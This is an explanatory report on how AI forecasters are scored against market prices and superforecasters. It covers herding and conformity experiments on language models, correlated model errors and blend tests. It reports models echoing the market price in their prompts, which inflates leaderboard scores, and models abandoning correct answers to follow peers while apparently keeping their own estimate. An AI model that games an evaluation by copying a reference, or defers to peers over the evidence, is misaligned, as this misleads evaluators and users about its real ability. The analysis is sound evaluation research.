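The published scores use the *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. For market questions, the institute first adds the market's average error across all questions back to the adjusted score, then calculates the index.

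Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, but later corrected that claim. On a single question, someone who believes the chance is 70% expects an index of 58 if they forecast 70%, and 70 if they forecast 100%. This incentive to exaggerate shrinks when the index covers many questions, because the institute averages the squared errors before taking the square root.

### GPT-4.5 copied the prices

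In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on the Tournament leaderboard's market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger attribute this to how closely GPT-4.5 followed the market prices in its prompts (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

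The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. In the data that Dominus later examined, half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. A system that could tell near-certain events from near-impossible ones would correlate strongly with those prices without seeing them. This ability is a less likely explanation for the exact matches and the tiny median distance, although a few matches at prices like 1% could be coincidences.

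Copying the market price made progress in AI forecasting harder to see, because a weak model and a strong one get similar scores if they both submit the same price. The best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year on the Tournament leaderboard, but by 0.036 a year on the Baseline leaderboard, where they had no price to copy.

Bastani and colleagues note that a model could improve on the ten-day-old market price by checking the market on the day, so GPT-4.5 could have done better by copying a newer price.

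GPT-4.5 wasn't necessarily herding, because the institute's models had no access to news, so it had little evidence of its own to weigh against the price.

### The score for copying the price

In August 2026, Dominus calculated what a system would score on market questions if it submitted the market price unchanged. Over 3,175 settled questions, the price in the prompt had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price on the day forecasts were due had a score of 0.0767. The table shows both scores converted to the Brier Index, alongside the scores of actual forecasters. The two figures for the institute's models are medians.

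| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| The institute's models without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's models with the price | 68.1 |
| A copy of the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| A copy of the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the leading AI system | 76.6 |

When the institute's models answered the same questions with and without the market price, seeing the price improved 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. But the models would have done better still by submitting the price unchanged. A typical model scored 68.1 with the price, while the price alone scored 70.93. These convert to Brier scores of about 0.102 and 0.085, so a typical model's changes added around 0.017 to the price's error.

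The 51.5 comes from runs that used simple prompts without news or tools, so it doesn't mean that AI systems can hardly forecast at all. A person who had read no news for months would also struggle to say whether a ceasefire will hold until Friday. The systems at the top of the Tournament leaderboard search for current information, and many of them combine several models.

### Does any forecaster beat the price?

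Dominus then compared all 527 entries that had at least 50 settled market questions with the market. For each entry, he resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how much its average adjusted score depended on which questions it got. After he corrected for running so many tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

The correction matters because a few entries will look better than the market by luck. Before the correction, 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, and the other 90 might have been equally good. If all 90 were exactly as accurate as the market, about two would still pass an ordinary test for beating it. Two entries passed, Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast.

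Dominus argues that these two deserve the ordinary test because other people had singled them out before he did his analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human comparison from the start. Their p-value was 0.017, so a lead over the market as large as theirs would be unlikely to arise by luck. The argument is less convincing for Cassi, despite its p-value of 0.004. The institute singled out Cassi because it was leading the table, on what must have been mostly the same questions, and the top entry among several hundred has probably had some luck.

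The figure of 442 makes the entries look slightly worse than they were. Dominus describes them as scoring below "the price they were handed", but his test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. An exact copy of the older price would have scored about 0.0076 worse on average than the newer one. Using published scores instead, he found 204 of 273 leaderboard entries at or below the score for copying the price in the prompt, so about a quarter did better than a copy, before any allowance for luck.

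Some markets are also easier to beat than others. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that beat the market on ForecastBench questions, with a Brier score of 0.075 against 0.097. The system did modestly worse than the market on a second set of questions, taken from more heavily traded markets. On the second set, a mixture of the system's forecasts and the market prices beat either alone, so the forecasts contained some information that the prices lacked.

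### Resemblance does not prove copying

Many other entries closely resemble the market price. Among 531 sets of forecasts, Dominus found 77 whose correlation with the market price was above 0.95, including nine above 0.99. Red-lizard, an anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, came within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its questions.

Dominus warns that these figures don't show how a system reached its answers. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so readers can't tell whether a system used the price in the question file, looked up a live one, or arrived at a similar number independently. Independent agreement is easy when the answer is nearly certain. For an almost impossible event, the system's forecast and the market price may well both be 1%.

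Running the same system with and without the price would be much more informative, as it was for the institute's own models. If a system's forecasts hardly changed without market prices, it probably wasn't copying them. Nobody has published such a test for the outside entries, including Cassi.

### Parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, based on the overall Tournament score. The p-values for a difference from the superforecasters were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. In March, the institute's trend line had projected parity in May 2027.

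A high p-value isn't evidence that two forecasters are equally good, since a test with few questions can miss real differences. The superforecasters' market score is based on 57 settled questions, but has the same weight in their overall score as 521 forecasts on dataset questions. The institute notes that the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially, and considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

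The bigger difficulty is that the AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions. In July 2024 the superforecasters beat the market by an average of 0.017 on the adjusted score, and Cassi beat it by 0.022 on questions from 2026. These margins are comparable only if the market was equally hard to beat both times. Cassi's lead is more impressive than it looks if prices have become more accurate since 2024, and less impressive if the newer questions come from less active markets. The institute acknowledges that this kind of extrapolation becomes less reliable as the human forecasts get older.

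AI forecasters do best relative to the market on questions where the price is near 50%, so a set with more such questions could make whoever answered it look better than they are. Dominus corrected for this, and the superforecasters' result hardly changed, moving from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

Changes in the published index over time are easy to misread:

| Brier Index on market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
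|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| A copy of the price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points, although they made no new forecasts, because the market's average error rose by 37% as more questions settled and the institute adds that average back into everyone's score. For the same reason, the best AI score rose by less than a point even though AI forecasting improved a lot relative to the market. The best system was half a point below a copy of the market price in April and more than four points above it by August.

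Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is only one point. A ten-day-old price and a current one differ by 1.3 points, so slightly newer information could account for the lead. The AI systems forecast on the final day, while the superforecasters worked over nine days. The superforecasters could have checked newer prices and updated their answers, but it isn't clear how many did.

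### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days after the institute's announcement. It has a commercial interest in the dispute, but some of its objections are sound.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with human forecasts from two years earlier, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although Good Judgment's own research shows that teams do better. The second objection is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see and discuss each other's forecasts about halfway through the nine days. But each question had only about eight forecasters on average, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives 16 as the minimum for a basic client order. An AI system that matches the 2024 group may therefore still fall short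 of the best that superforecasters can do.

The company also objects that many market questions are about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. If AI systems are especially good at looking up statistics, a lead on such questions is weaker evidence of how well they judge unusual political events.

Good Judgment argues that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or just combine market prices. A system that copied one market price would score 71 or 72, so copying one price can't explain Cassi's 76.6 unless Cassi was lucky. Cassi might still depend heavily on prices, since an average of several markets could be more accurate than any one of them. An earlier Cassi entry, which Kučinskas and colleagues list as "ensemble_2_crowdadj", presumably used a crowd's forecasts to adjust its own.

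Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Unlike ForecastBench, it compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the same decisions. The AI performed as well as the market, and in explaining one forecast, the AI wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. This explanation suggests that the AI got much of its accuracy from the market, which the tie alone would not show, because an independent forecaster as good as the market could also have tied with it.

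According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters did better than the market. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. One such success is very weak evidence, because a market price of 92% would have had a Brier penalty of only 0.0064. Someone who rounds every likely event up to 100% will usually beat the market by a similar amount, then score much worse than the market when one of those events doesn't happen.

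After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders in futures markets swung sharply towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. An AI system that followed the market would have made the same mistake, and anyone using it to check the market would have been falsely reassured.

### Newer human forecasts

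The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment doubts that the new round will fix the problems it sees in the first one.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026, so Good Judgment's remark in July that they were winning "by a large margin" no longer holds. However, four of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every AI system.

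This comparison supports the parity finding without extrapolating from 2024, since the people and the AI systems faced the same questions in the same season. The AI systems may also have had less to copy. In earlier rounds, Metaculus collected their forecasts before revealing the community forecast, although they could still look up prices for similar questions on other sites.

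## Which parts of the herding research carry over to AI systems?

Theories of herding explain why people would report something other than their best estimate. An AI system has no salary or reputation to protect, but training can push its answers towards a consensus without giving it any motive to agree. The table lists the main elements of the human theories with their closest equivalents in AI.

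| Human forecasters | AI systems | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | What the model can work out without the reference | Tested, by running models with and without the reference |
| Seeing other people's forecasts | A reference in the prompt or in search results | Tested for market prices and for other agents' answers |
| Pay for matching the consensus | Training that rewards closeness to a reference | Follows from the mathematics, and fits the speech recognition models that reproduced transcription errors |
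| Fear of a lone mistake | Developers keeping whichever version agrees best with a reference | Inferred |
| Prizes for standing out | Leaderboards that bring attention to whoever comes first | Inferred |
| Information cascades | Models that see earlier models' choices | Tested |

Selection by developers can have much the same effect as training. If a developer builds 50 versions of a system and releases the one closest to an official forecast, that version will tend to share the official forecast's errors. This can happen even if no version shades its forecasts toward the official one, as analysts may do when they expect their employer to reward agreement.

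### Training on a reference

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of past questions and penalizes it by the squared distance between its answer and the crowd's forecast, r. For questions with a given set of inputs x, such as the wording and some news articles, the answer with the lowest average penalty is the crowd's average forecast, E[r | x]. If y is the outcome, this is

E[r | x] = E[y | x] + E[r − y | x].

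The first term on the right is the chance of the event given the inputs, which is what the model would learn if the developer trained it on outcomes. The second term is the part of the crowd's error that the inputs predict.

For example, suppose the crowd gives new products an average 60% chance of launching on time, but only 45% do. A model trained on the crowd's forecasts will learn to answer 60%, while one trained on outcomes will learn to answer 45%. The first model's error comes from the crowd's optimism in its training data, not from a fear of standing out.

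A model trained to match a crowd's forecasts can be less noisy than the crowd, because the crowd's random errors average out over many questions. But the model will also learn to ignore evidence that the crowd ignores. Suppose some articles mention a failed safety test, which cuts the chance of an on-time launch to 20%, but the crowd rarely notices and still says 60%. The answer that scores best in training is 60%, whether or not the article mentions the failed test.

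A developer could also train on both outcomes and the crowd's forecasts. If the penalty for answering f is (f − y)² + λ(f − r)², the best answer is

(E[y | x] + λE[r | x])/(1 + λ).

This is the shading formula for a person who loses something by departing from the consensus, except that here the developer chooses λ. With λ = 1, the model in the product example would answer 52.5%.

### A filter based on distance from the crowd

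Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, used the crowd's forecasts to choose training data for GPT-4. They had language models write 73,632 forecasts of past events, with reasoning, and kept only those with a better Brier score than the crowd's. They discarded any that differed from the crowd's forecast by more than 15 percentage points and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's. This left 13,253 training examples, of which they used the most recent 6,000.

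The 0.15 limit was meant to prevent overconfidence, which could result from keeping only forecasts that beat the crowd. If the crowd says 60%, a forecast of 99% beats it when the event happens, and a forecast of 1% beats it when the event doesn't, even if nothing justified either forecast. A model trained on such forecasts would learn to give extreme probabilities.

With the limit, only forecasts between 60% and 75% were kept when the event happened. If the averaging gave both forecasts equal weight, a 75% forecast became 67.5% when averaged with the crowd's 60%, so no training example could be more than 7.5 points from the crowd.

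This reduces the problem of hindsight, but it discards well-founded dissent along with lucky guesses. Even if the evidence supported a forecast of 90%, the model isn't trained to imitate it. This probably did little harm at the time, because the crowd had a Brier score of 0.149 and the best model without the new system had a worse score of 0.208. It would do more harm with today's best systems, which are much closer to the best human forecasters. A developer could instead reward every forecast by its Brier score, which penalizes extreme forecasts when they fail.

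Halawi and colleagues trained the model to do more than copy the crowd, since outcomes still determined which side of the crowd's forecast the training examples fell on. Their complete system scored 0.179, compared with 0.186 without the trained model. Combining the system's forecasts with the crowd's gave 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the crowd's lacked. None of the three ablation tests in the paper removed the distance limit, so its own effect is unknown.

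### Language models in a laboratory market

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment on herding, using language models in place of people. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran the original experiment with 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

Traders took turns buying or selling an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each could see the earlier trades and the current price, and received a private signal about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time. Before learning their signal, traders stated what they would do if it was good and what they would do if it was bad. A trader who gave the same answer for both was ignoring the signal.

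In the first version of the experiment, the price adjusted fully to each trade, so following the signal was always the most profitable choice. In the second, the price adjusted too slowly, so after several purchases it could be profitable to buy even with a bad signal.

The table shows the percentage of decisions of each kind. In an updated version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) added the split between the human subjects' trades with and against the majority.

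| Decision | People, first version | AI, first version | People, second version | AI, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal both times | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Same trade for both signals | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| – with the majority of earlier trades | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| – against the majority | 8.9 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
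| No trade for either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |

The AI models never went against their own signal to follow the majority. Hansen and Lee describe the models as more rational than the professionals, but in the second version this made the models miss the most profitable choice in about 37% of their decisions.

The models' written explanations show why. In one session, the earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered only its own signal, which was 70% accurate, and calculated that the asset was worth 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. With the earlier trades included, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either signal. This is closer to the overconfidence of the Estimize users, who gave their own evidence too much weight, than to ideal reasoning.

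Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which they told the models when following the majority was the best choice. The models then followed the majority in 47% of decisions, although it was the best choice in 82%. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15 lire, the experiment's currency.

The results also depended on the labels. The original signals were white for good and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all its decisions backwards, which made up a quarter of all decisions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, behaved much the same with either set of colours.

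### Choosing songs by popularity

AI agents followed each other much more in an experiment where they had less evidence of their own. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted the Music Lab study, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. The AI version used 48 newly generated songs and 13 models. Each agent saw the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

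For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing other agents' recommendations. Others were placed in separate groups of 720, where each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

Seeing the counts significantly changed the results for all 13 models. A standard measure compared the songs' shares of recommendations with and without counts. By this measure, the shift was about nine times as large for the models as it had been for people when the list was in random order, and four times as large when it was sorted by popularity. For every model, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to the independent agents did.

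More capable models were less susceptible to herding. Models designed to reason before answering moved less than half as far as the others, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the list was sorted. The human comparison is rough, because people in the original study listened to recordings and downloaded songs, while the models read lyrics.

The two experiments probably produced different results because their agents had different evidence. The market experiment gave each model a signal with a stated accuracy, from which it could calculate an answer. In the other experiment, agents chose among unfamiliar titles and had little evidence besides the counts. A forecasting question can resemble either situation, depending on how much the model knows about the subject.

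### Giving up correct answers

Other researchers have adapted Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people often went along with a group that unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 open-weight models questions, then asked them again after telling each model what other models had supposedly answered. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to the others' wrong one.

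| Other models' answers | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect a model to keep a lucky guess when others disagree. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that models had kept when one other model disagreed. When shown four wrong answers, models still changed 14.7% of these on general knowledge and 34.4% on hard science. Models changed their answers more often in subjects where they were less accurate, but their size made no clear difference.

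A model that switches to its peers' unanimous answer isn't always herding. Suppose a model and its four peers are each right half the time on questions with four options, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If the model picks A and all four peers pick B, there is a 94% chance that B is right, so the model should switch. If the four peers are identical copies that always make the same mistakes, their agreement counts as only one opinion, and A and B are equally likely.

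Hussain and Nielbo also tested the opposite case, where the model was wrong and its peers were right. The methods they tried for making models resist wrong answers also made them reject right ones. The strongest published method, Reflection, saved an extra 7.9% of correct answers on general knowledge but reduced the rate at which models accepted corrections by 15.3 percentage points.

Asking models to reason through the question first improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where they could reliably derive the answer. On hard science and factual recall, it had the same trade-off as the other methods.

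In Asch's experiments, a single ally was enough to help many people resist the pressure to conform. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested this with groups of seven peers. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer steadily less often as the number of allies rose, from 7.1% of the time with none to 0.2% with five. The smallest models hardly changed until the allies were close to a majority.

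The newest models also respond to a group's answer, at least when it is plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, sentences with a missing word. To find which words each model preferred, they had it fill in each blank 100 times in separate sessions. The model then chose between its favourite word and an alternative, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all chosen the alternative.

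With ten participants, the models chose the alternative an average of 49 percentage points more often when it was another word they already used often. The increase was 30 points for a word close in meaning that they had never used, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. The effect grew as the number of participants rose from one to five, then levelled off. For words the models already used, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

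These sentences have no single correct answer, so switching to another suitable word isn't a mistake. If probabilities work the same way, a market price of 60% would influence a model that leans towards 65% more than it would influence one that is sure of 95%. This is only an inference, because the experiment didn't involve forecasts.

It is harder to say whether a model that changes its answer has also changed its estimate. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked inside models for traces of the premise behind their original answer. Qwen3.5-4B rarely gave in to its peers, and when it did, the trace was about as strong as when they had agreed with it. This resembles the behavior of a person who keeps their opinion but reports the group's. Llama gave in 90% of the time, and when it did, only 6% of the trace remained. But just mentioning a rival premise weakened Llama's trace about as much, so a weak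 trace doesn't prove that the model had been persuaded.

### Similar errors without any influence

AI forecasters can also make the same mistakes without seeing each other's answers. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. The models answered separately, yet the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably learned in training barely changed this figure.

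Spiro suggests three causes: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar network designs. None requires one model to influence another.

The correlation of 0.77 somewhat exaggerates how many faults the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome shifts everyone's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has shown any particular bias.

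Metaculus forecasters had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If we treat 0.084 as unavoidable error, the models' errors would have a correlation of roughly 0.5 even if their other mistakes were independent. The actual correlation was 0.77, which suggests that the models also shared avoidable mistakes or lacked the same information. They had only the question and its background text, and could not look up the news.

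For agreement scores, it matters more whether AI systems share errors with people. Spiro compared the models' average bias on each of five topics with that of Metaculus forecasters. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87, as we would expect if the models had learned human biases from text. But the correlation was −0.28 on later questions, and a correlation across five topics is very weak evidence.

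Part of the similarity between models comes from how developers train them. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers raters prefer. The correlation between errors in repeated runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model.

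If n forecasters' errors all have correlation ρ with each other, they are worth about as much as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ρ = 0.70, ten copies of a model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and so are a thousand copies. Begin and colleagues ran a small market with ten copies of a Llama model as traders, and its answers were no more accurate than those of a single copy.

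Using different models helped more. The average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. These figures come from questions designed around common misconceptions, so the correlations may be lower on ordinary forecasting questions.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) studied real forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model trained for forecasting differed more. The best combination of five forecasts the researchers found used two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

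Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combination's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. With so few questions, the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, an evaluator who scored the models by agreement with the average of GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi would probably have underrated Grok 4's value to the group.

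A model can have a low error correlation and still be inaccurate. In *TimeSeek* (2026), Intellect-3 had the lowest error correlation of the models tested, at 0.19, but was inaccurate on the most uncertain questions.

### Where the comparison fails

Findings about careers don't carry over directly, because a language model has no job to lose. Hansen and Lee varied the stakes in their market experiment. In the second version of the experiment, the models followed their signals both times in 97% of decisions when its currency was worthless and in 95% when each lira was worth a million pounds. Telling the models to act like people driven partly by greed and fear didn't make them follow the majority either.

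The developer has a reputation and can protect it through training and selection. A company that wants to avoid embarrassing forecasts could reward its model for staying near the market price. The reasoning about human forecasters' careers would then apply to the company's choice of reward, even though the model has no career.

The theory of contests applies differently to AI systems because a developer can enter 20 versions of a model in a leaderboard, while a person has to choose one forecast. If the versions are equally good and their luck is independent, the top score will on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations above their true level. Versions that give identical answers would not produce this gain, so the developer has an incentive to make them differ. Contests could therefore spread out AI forecasts even if no model exaggerates, although this is an inference from the theory about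 humans.

Researchers have a major advantage when they study models instead of people, who can't forget a consensus after seeing it, because they can repeat the test. An evaluator can give the same model the same question in two fresh sessions and include the reference in only one, as ForecastBench does with market prices. If the reference is 40% and the model answers 70% without it and 55% with it, the reference has moved the answer halfway toward itself. Researchers can then use the outcomes of many such questions to check whether that shift made the model more accurate.

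Hiding the reference during a test doesn't remove what the model learned from references in training. The model in the product-launch example would still answer 60% without seeing the crowd's forecast, so it would give the same answer in both sessions and the test would show no influence.

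## How can correct dissent be told from error?

The outcome of one question is weak evidence about whether the system or the consensus was right. Suppose a system gives an event a 70% chance and the consensus gives it 40%. If the event happens, the odds that the system's probability was correct rise by a factor of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and if it doesn't, they halve. An evaluator therefore needs many such disagreements, or some other kind of evidence.

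### How many questions does it take?

Suppose the system's probability p is right and the consensus differs from it by δ. The system's expected Brier advantage is then δ² per question. Luck makes the advantage on a single question vary with a standard deviation of 2δ√(p(1 − p)), and averaging over n independent questions divides this by √n. A result is significant at the 5% level if the average is at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. The system has an even chance of reaching that level when

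n = 3.84 × 4p(1 − p)/δ²,

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. For an 80% chance, 7.85 replaces 3.84.

| System (correct) | Consensus | Questions for an even chance | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 36 | 73 |
| 90% | 80% | 138 | 283 |
| 70% | 60% | 323 | 659 |
| 50% | 40% | 384 | 785 |

Real tests usually need more questions than this, because ten questions about the same election may provide little more evidence than one, and few systems are exactly right. If the true chance is 55% when the system forecasts 70% and the consensus is 40%, both are off by 15 points, and no number of such questions will show that one is more accurate.

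MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives a rule for judging whether a forecaster's lead could be luck, without knowing the true probabilities. If two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, the standard deviation due to luck in the difference between their average scores over n questions is at most δ/√n. With forecasts 10 percentage points apart and 100 questions, a lead of less than 0.02 could easily be luck. MacKay won a World Cup forecasting tournament at the University of York in 2010, beating a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds by 0.002 over 64 matches. He concludes that the win was probably luck.

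Past events provide hundreds of questions quickly, but a system can seem skilled at dissent only because its training data contained the answers. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found that large commercial models' advantage over small ones fell from 35.8% to 8.9% when the comparison included only questions settled after every model's training data ended.

Web searches can leak answers too. For *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results while questions were still open, then repeated the searches after 60 of the questions had settled, requesting only older pages. The Brier score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 0.224 with the saved results to 0.137 with the later ones. The market price scored 0.176 on the full set of questions, so the leaked answers would have made a mediocre forecaster seem better than the market.

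### Why subtracting the consensus's score doesn't change the ranking

Some evaluators subtract the market's score from each system's score, hoping to reward systems that add something to the market's forecast. If every system answers the same questions, this doesn't change the gaps between their scores, because the evaluator subtracts the same amount from each. Suppose the market's average Brier score is 0.10, system A's is 0.12 and system B's is 0.09. After the subtraction, A has 0.02 and B has −0.01, so B is still ahead by 0.03.

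The subtraction shows which systems beat the market, and it can change the ranking when systems answer different questions, which is why ForecastBench uses it.

But the subtraction doesn't stop a system from ranking highly by copying the market price. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by a forecasting developer, proves that subtracting leaves the ranking unchanged and confirms this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In the July 2024 round, 14 of the top 15 entries had the market price in their prompts. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, scored 0.100, while the price scored 0.069 (lower is better). GPT-4o came first by staying closer to the price than its rivals did.

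### Does the system improve the consensus?

To find out whether a system has information that the consensus lacks, an evaluator can combine the two:

blend = consensus + w × (system − consensus),

where w is the weight on the system. If the blend is more accurate than the consensus alone, the system has added something.

This can happen even if the system is the worse forecaster. Suppose the market gives every event in a set a 60% chance, but half of the events have a 70% chance and half have a 50% chance. A system distinguishes the two groups but exaggerates the difference, forecasting 90% and 30%. Its expected Brier score is 0.27, against 0.24 for the market. A blend with w = 1/3 gives the true probabilities, 70% and 50%, and scores 0.23. An ordinary ranking would still put this system below one that only copies the market.

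Tiwari and colleagues use A for the average squared disagreement and M for the average of each disagreement multiplied by the market's error. The best weight is −M/A, and it improves the Brier score by M²/A. In the example, A is 0.09 and M is −0.03, which gives a weight of 1/3 and an improvement of 0.01.

The evaluator has to choose the weight using one set of questions and test it on another. On the first set, the blend can't do worse than the market, because a weight of zero reproduces the market's forecast.

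Three studies have tried this on real forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| Study and questions | AI alone | Consensus alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIA Forecaster*, heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Tiwari and colleagues, mixed sources | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Tao and colleagues, 50% weight on the market | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.189 |
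| Tao and colleagues, 80% weight on the market | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 |

*AIA Forecaster*, from November 2025, found that the best blend of AI forecast and market price for heavily traded markets gave the AI about a third of the weight. The 1,610 questions came from 322 markets at five dates each, so they are weaker evidence than 1,610 independent questions would be. On the ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.075, and adding the market price made it slightly worse. The system had probably used the price already, since it scored 0.075 when the researchers showed it the price and 0.085 when they hid it.

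Tiwari and colleagues got a 3.35% improvement by mixing in weaker models (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The improvement was near zero for Polymarket and larger for Manifold, where people bet with play money. The models' combined weight averaged 20% on the quarter of questions with the fewest participants and 3% on the quarter with the most. A later test on 1,173 new questions, covering 947 separate events, was inconclusive. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 1,800 events.

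Tao and colleagues' results, from November 2026, are less encouraging. They gave four models the same saved search results, with market prices removed, and averaged the models' forecasts. Blending this average with the market price, with 80% of the weight on the market, scored slightly worse than the market alone. A blend's Brier score is quadratic in the weight, so the scores in the table imply that no positive weight on the models would have helped. But with only 144 questions, the difference of 0.003 is about one standard deviation by MacKay's rule, so it could be due to chance.

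The AI systems in these studies also had access to different information. *AIA Forecaster* ran its own searches and combined ten forecasts, while Tao and colleagues' models could read only what the researchers had saved. When those models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attribute almost three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. A blend test therefore measures a model together with its search tools.

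Some markets may be easier to improve on. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied "mention markets", where people bet on whether a company will use particular words. A mix of the market price and a model's forecasts beat the price alone. The model helped most when the price was least decisive.

### A near-zero estimate

The June 2026 Vaticinus preprint is much more pessimistic. It predicts outcomes from the market price alone, then from the price and a model's forecast together, and measures how much the fit improves. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the average improvement was about 0.001 *nats*, a unit based on natural logarithms, so adding a model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. Adding superforecasters' forecasts improved the fit by about 0.09 nats, or 9%.

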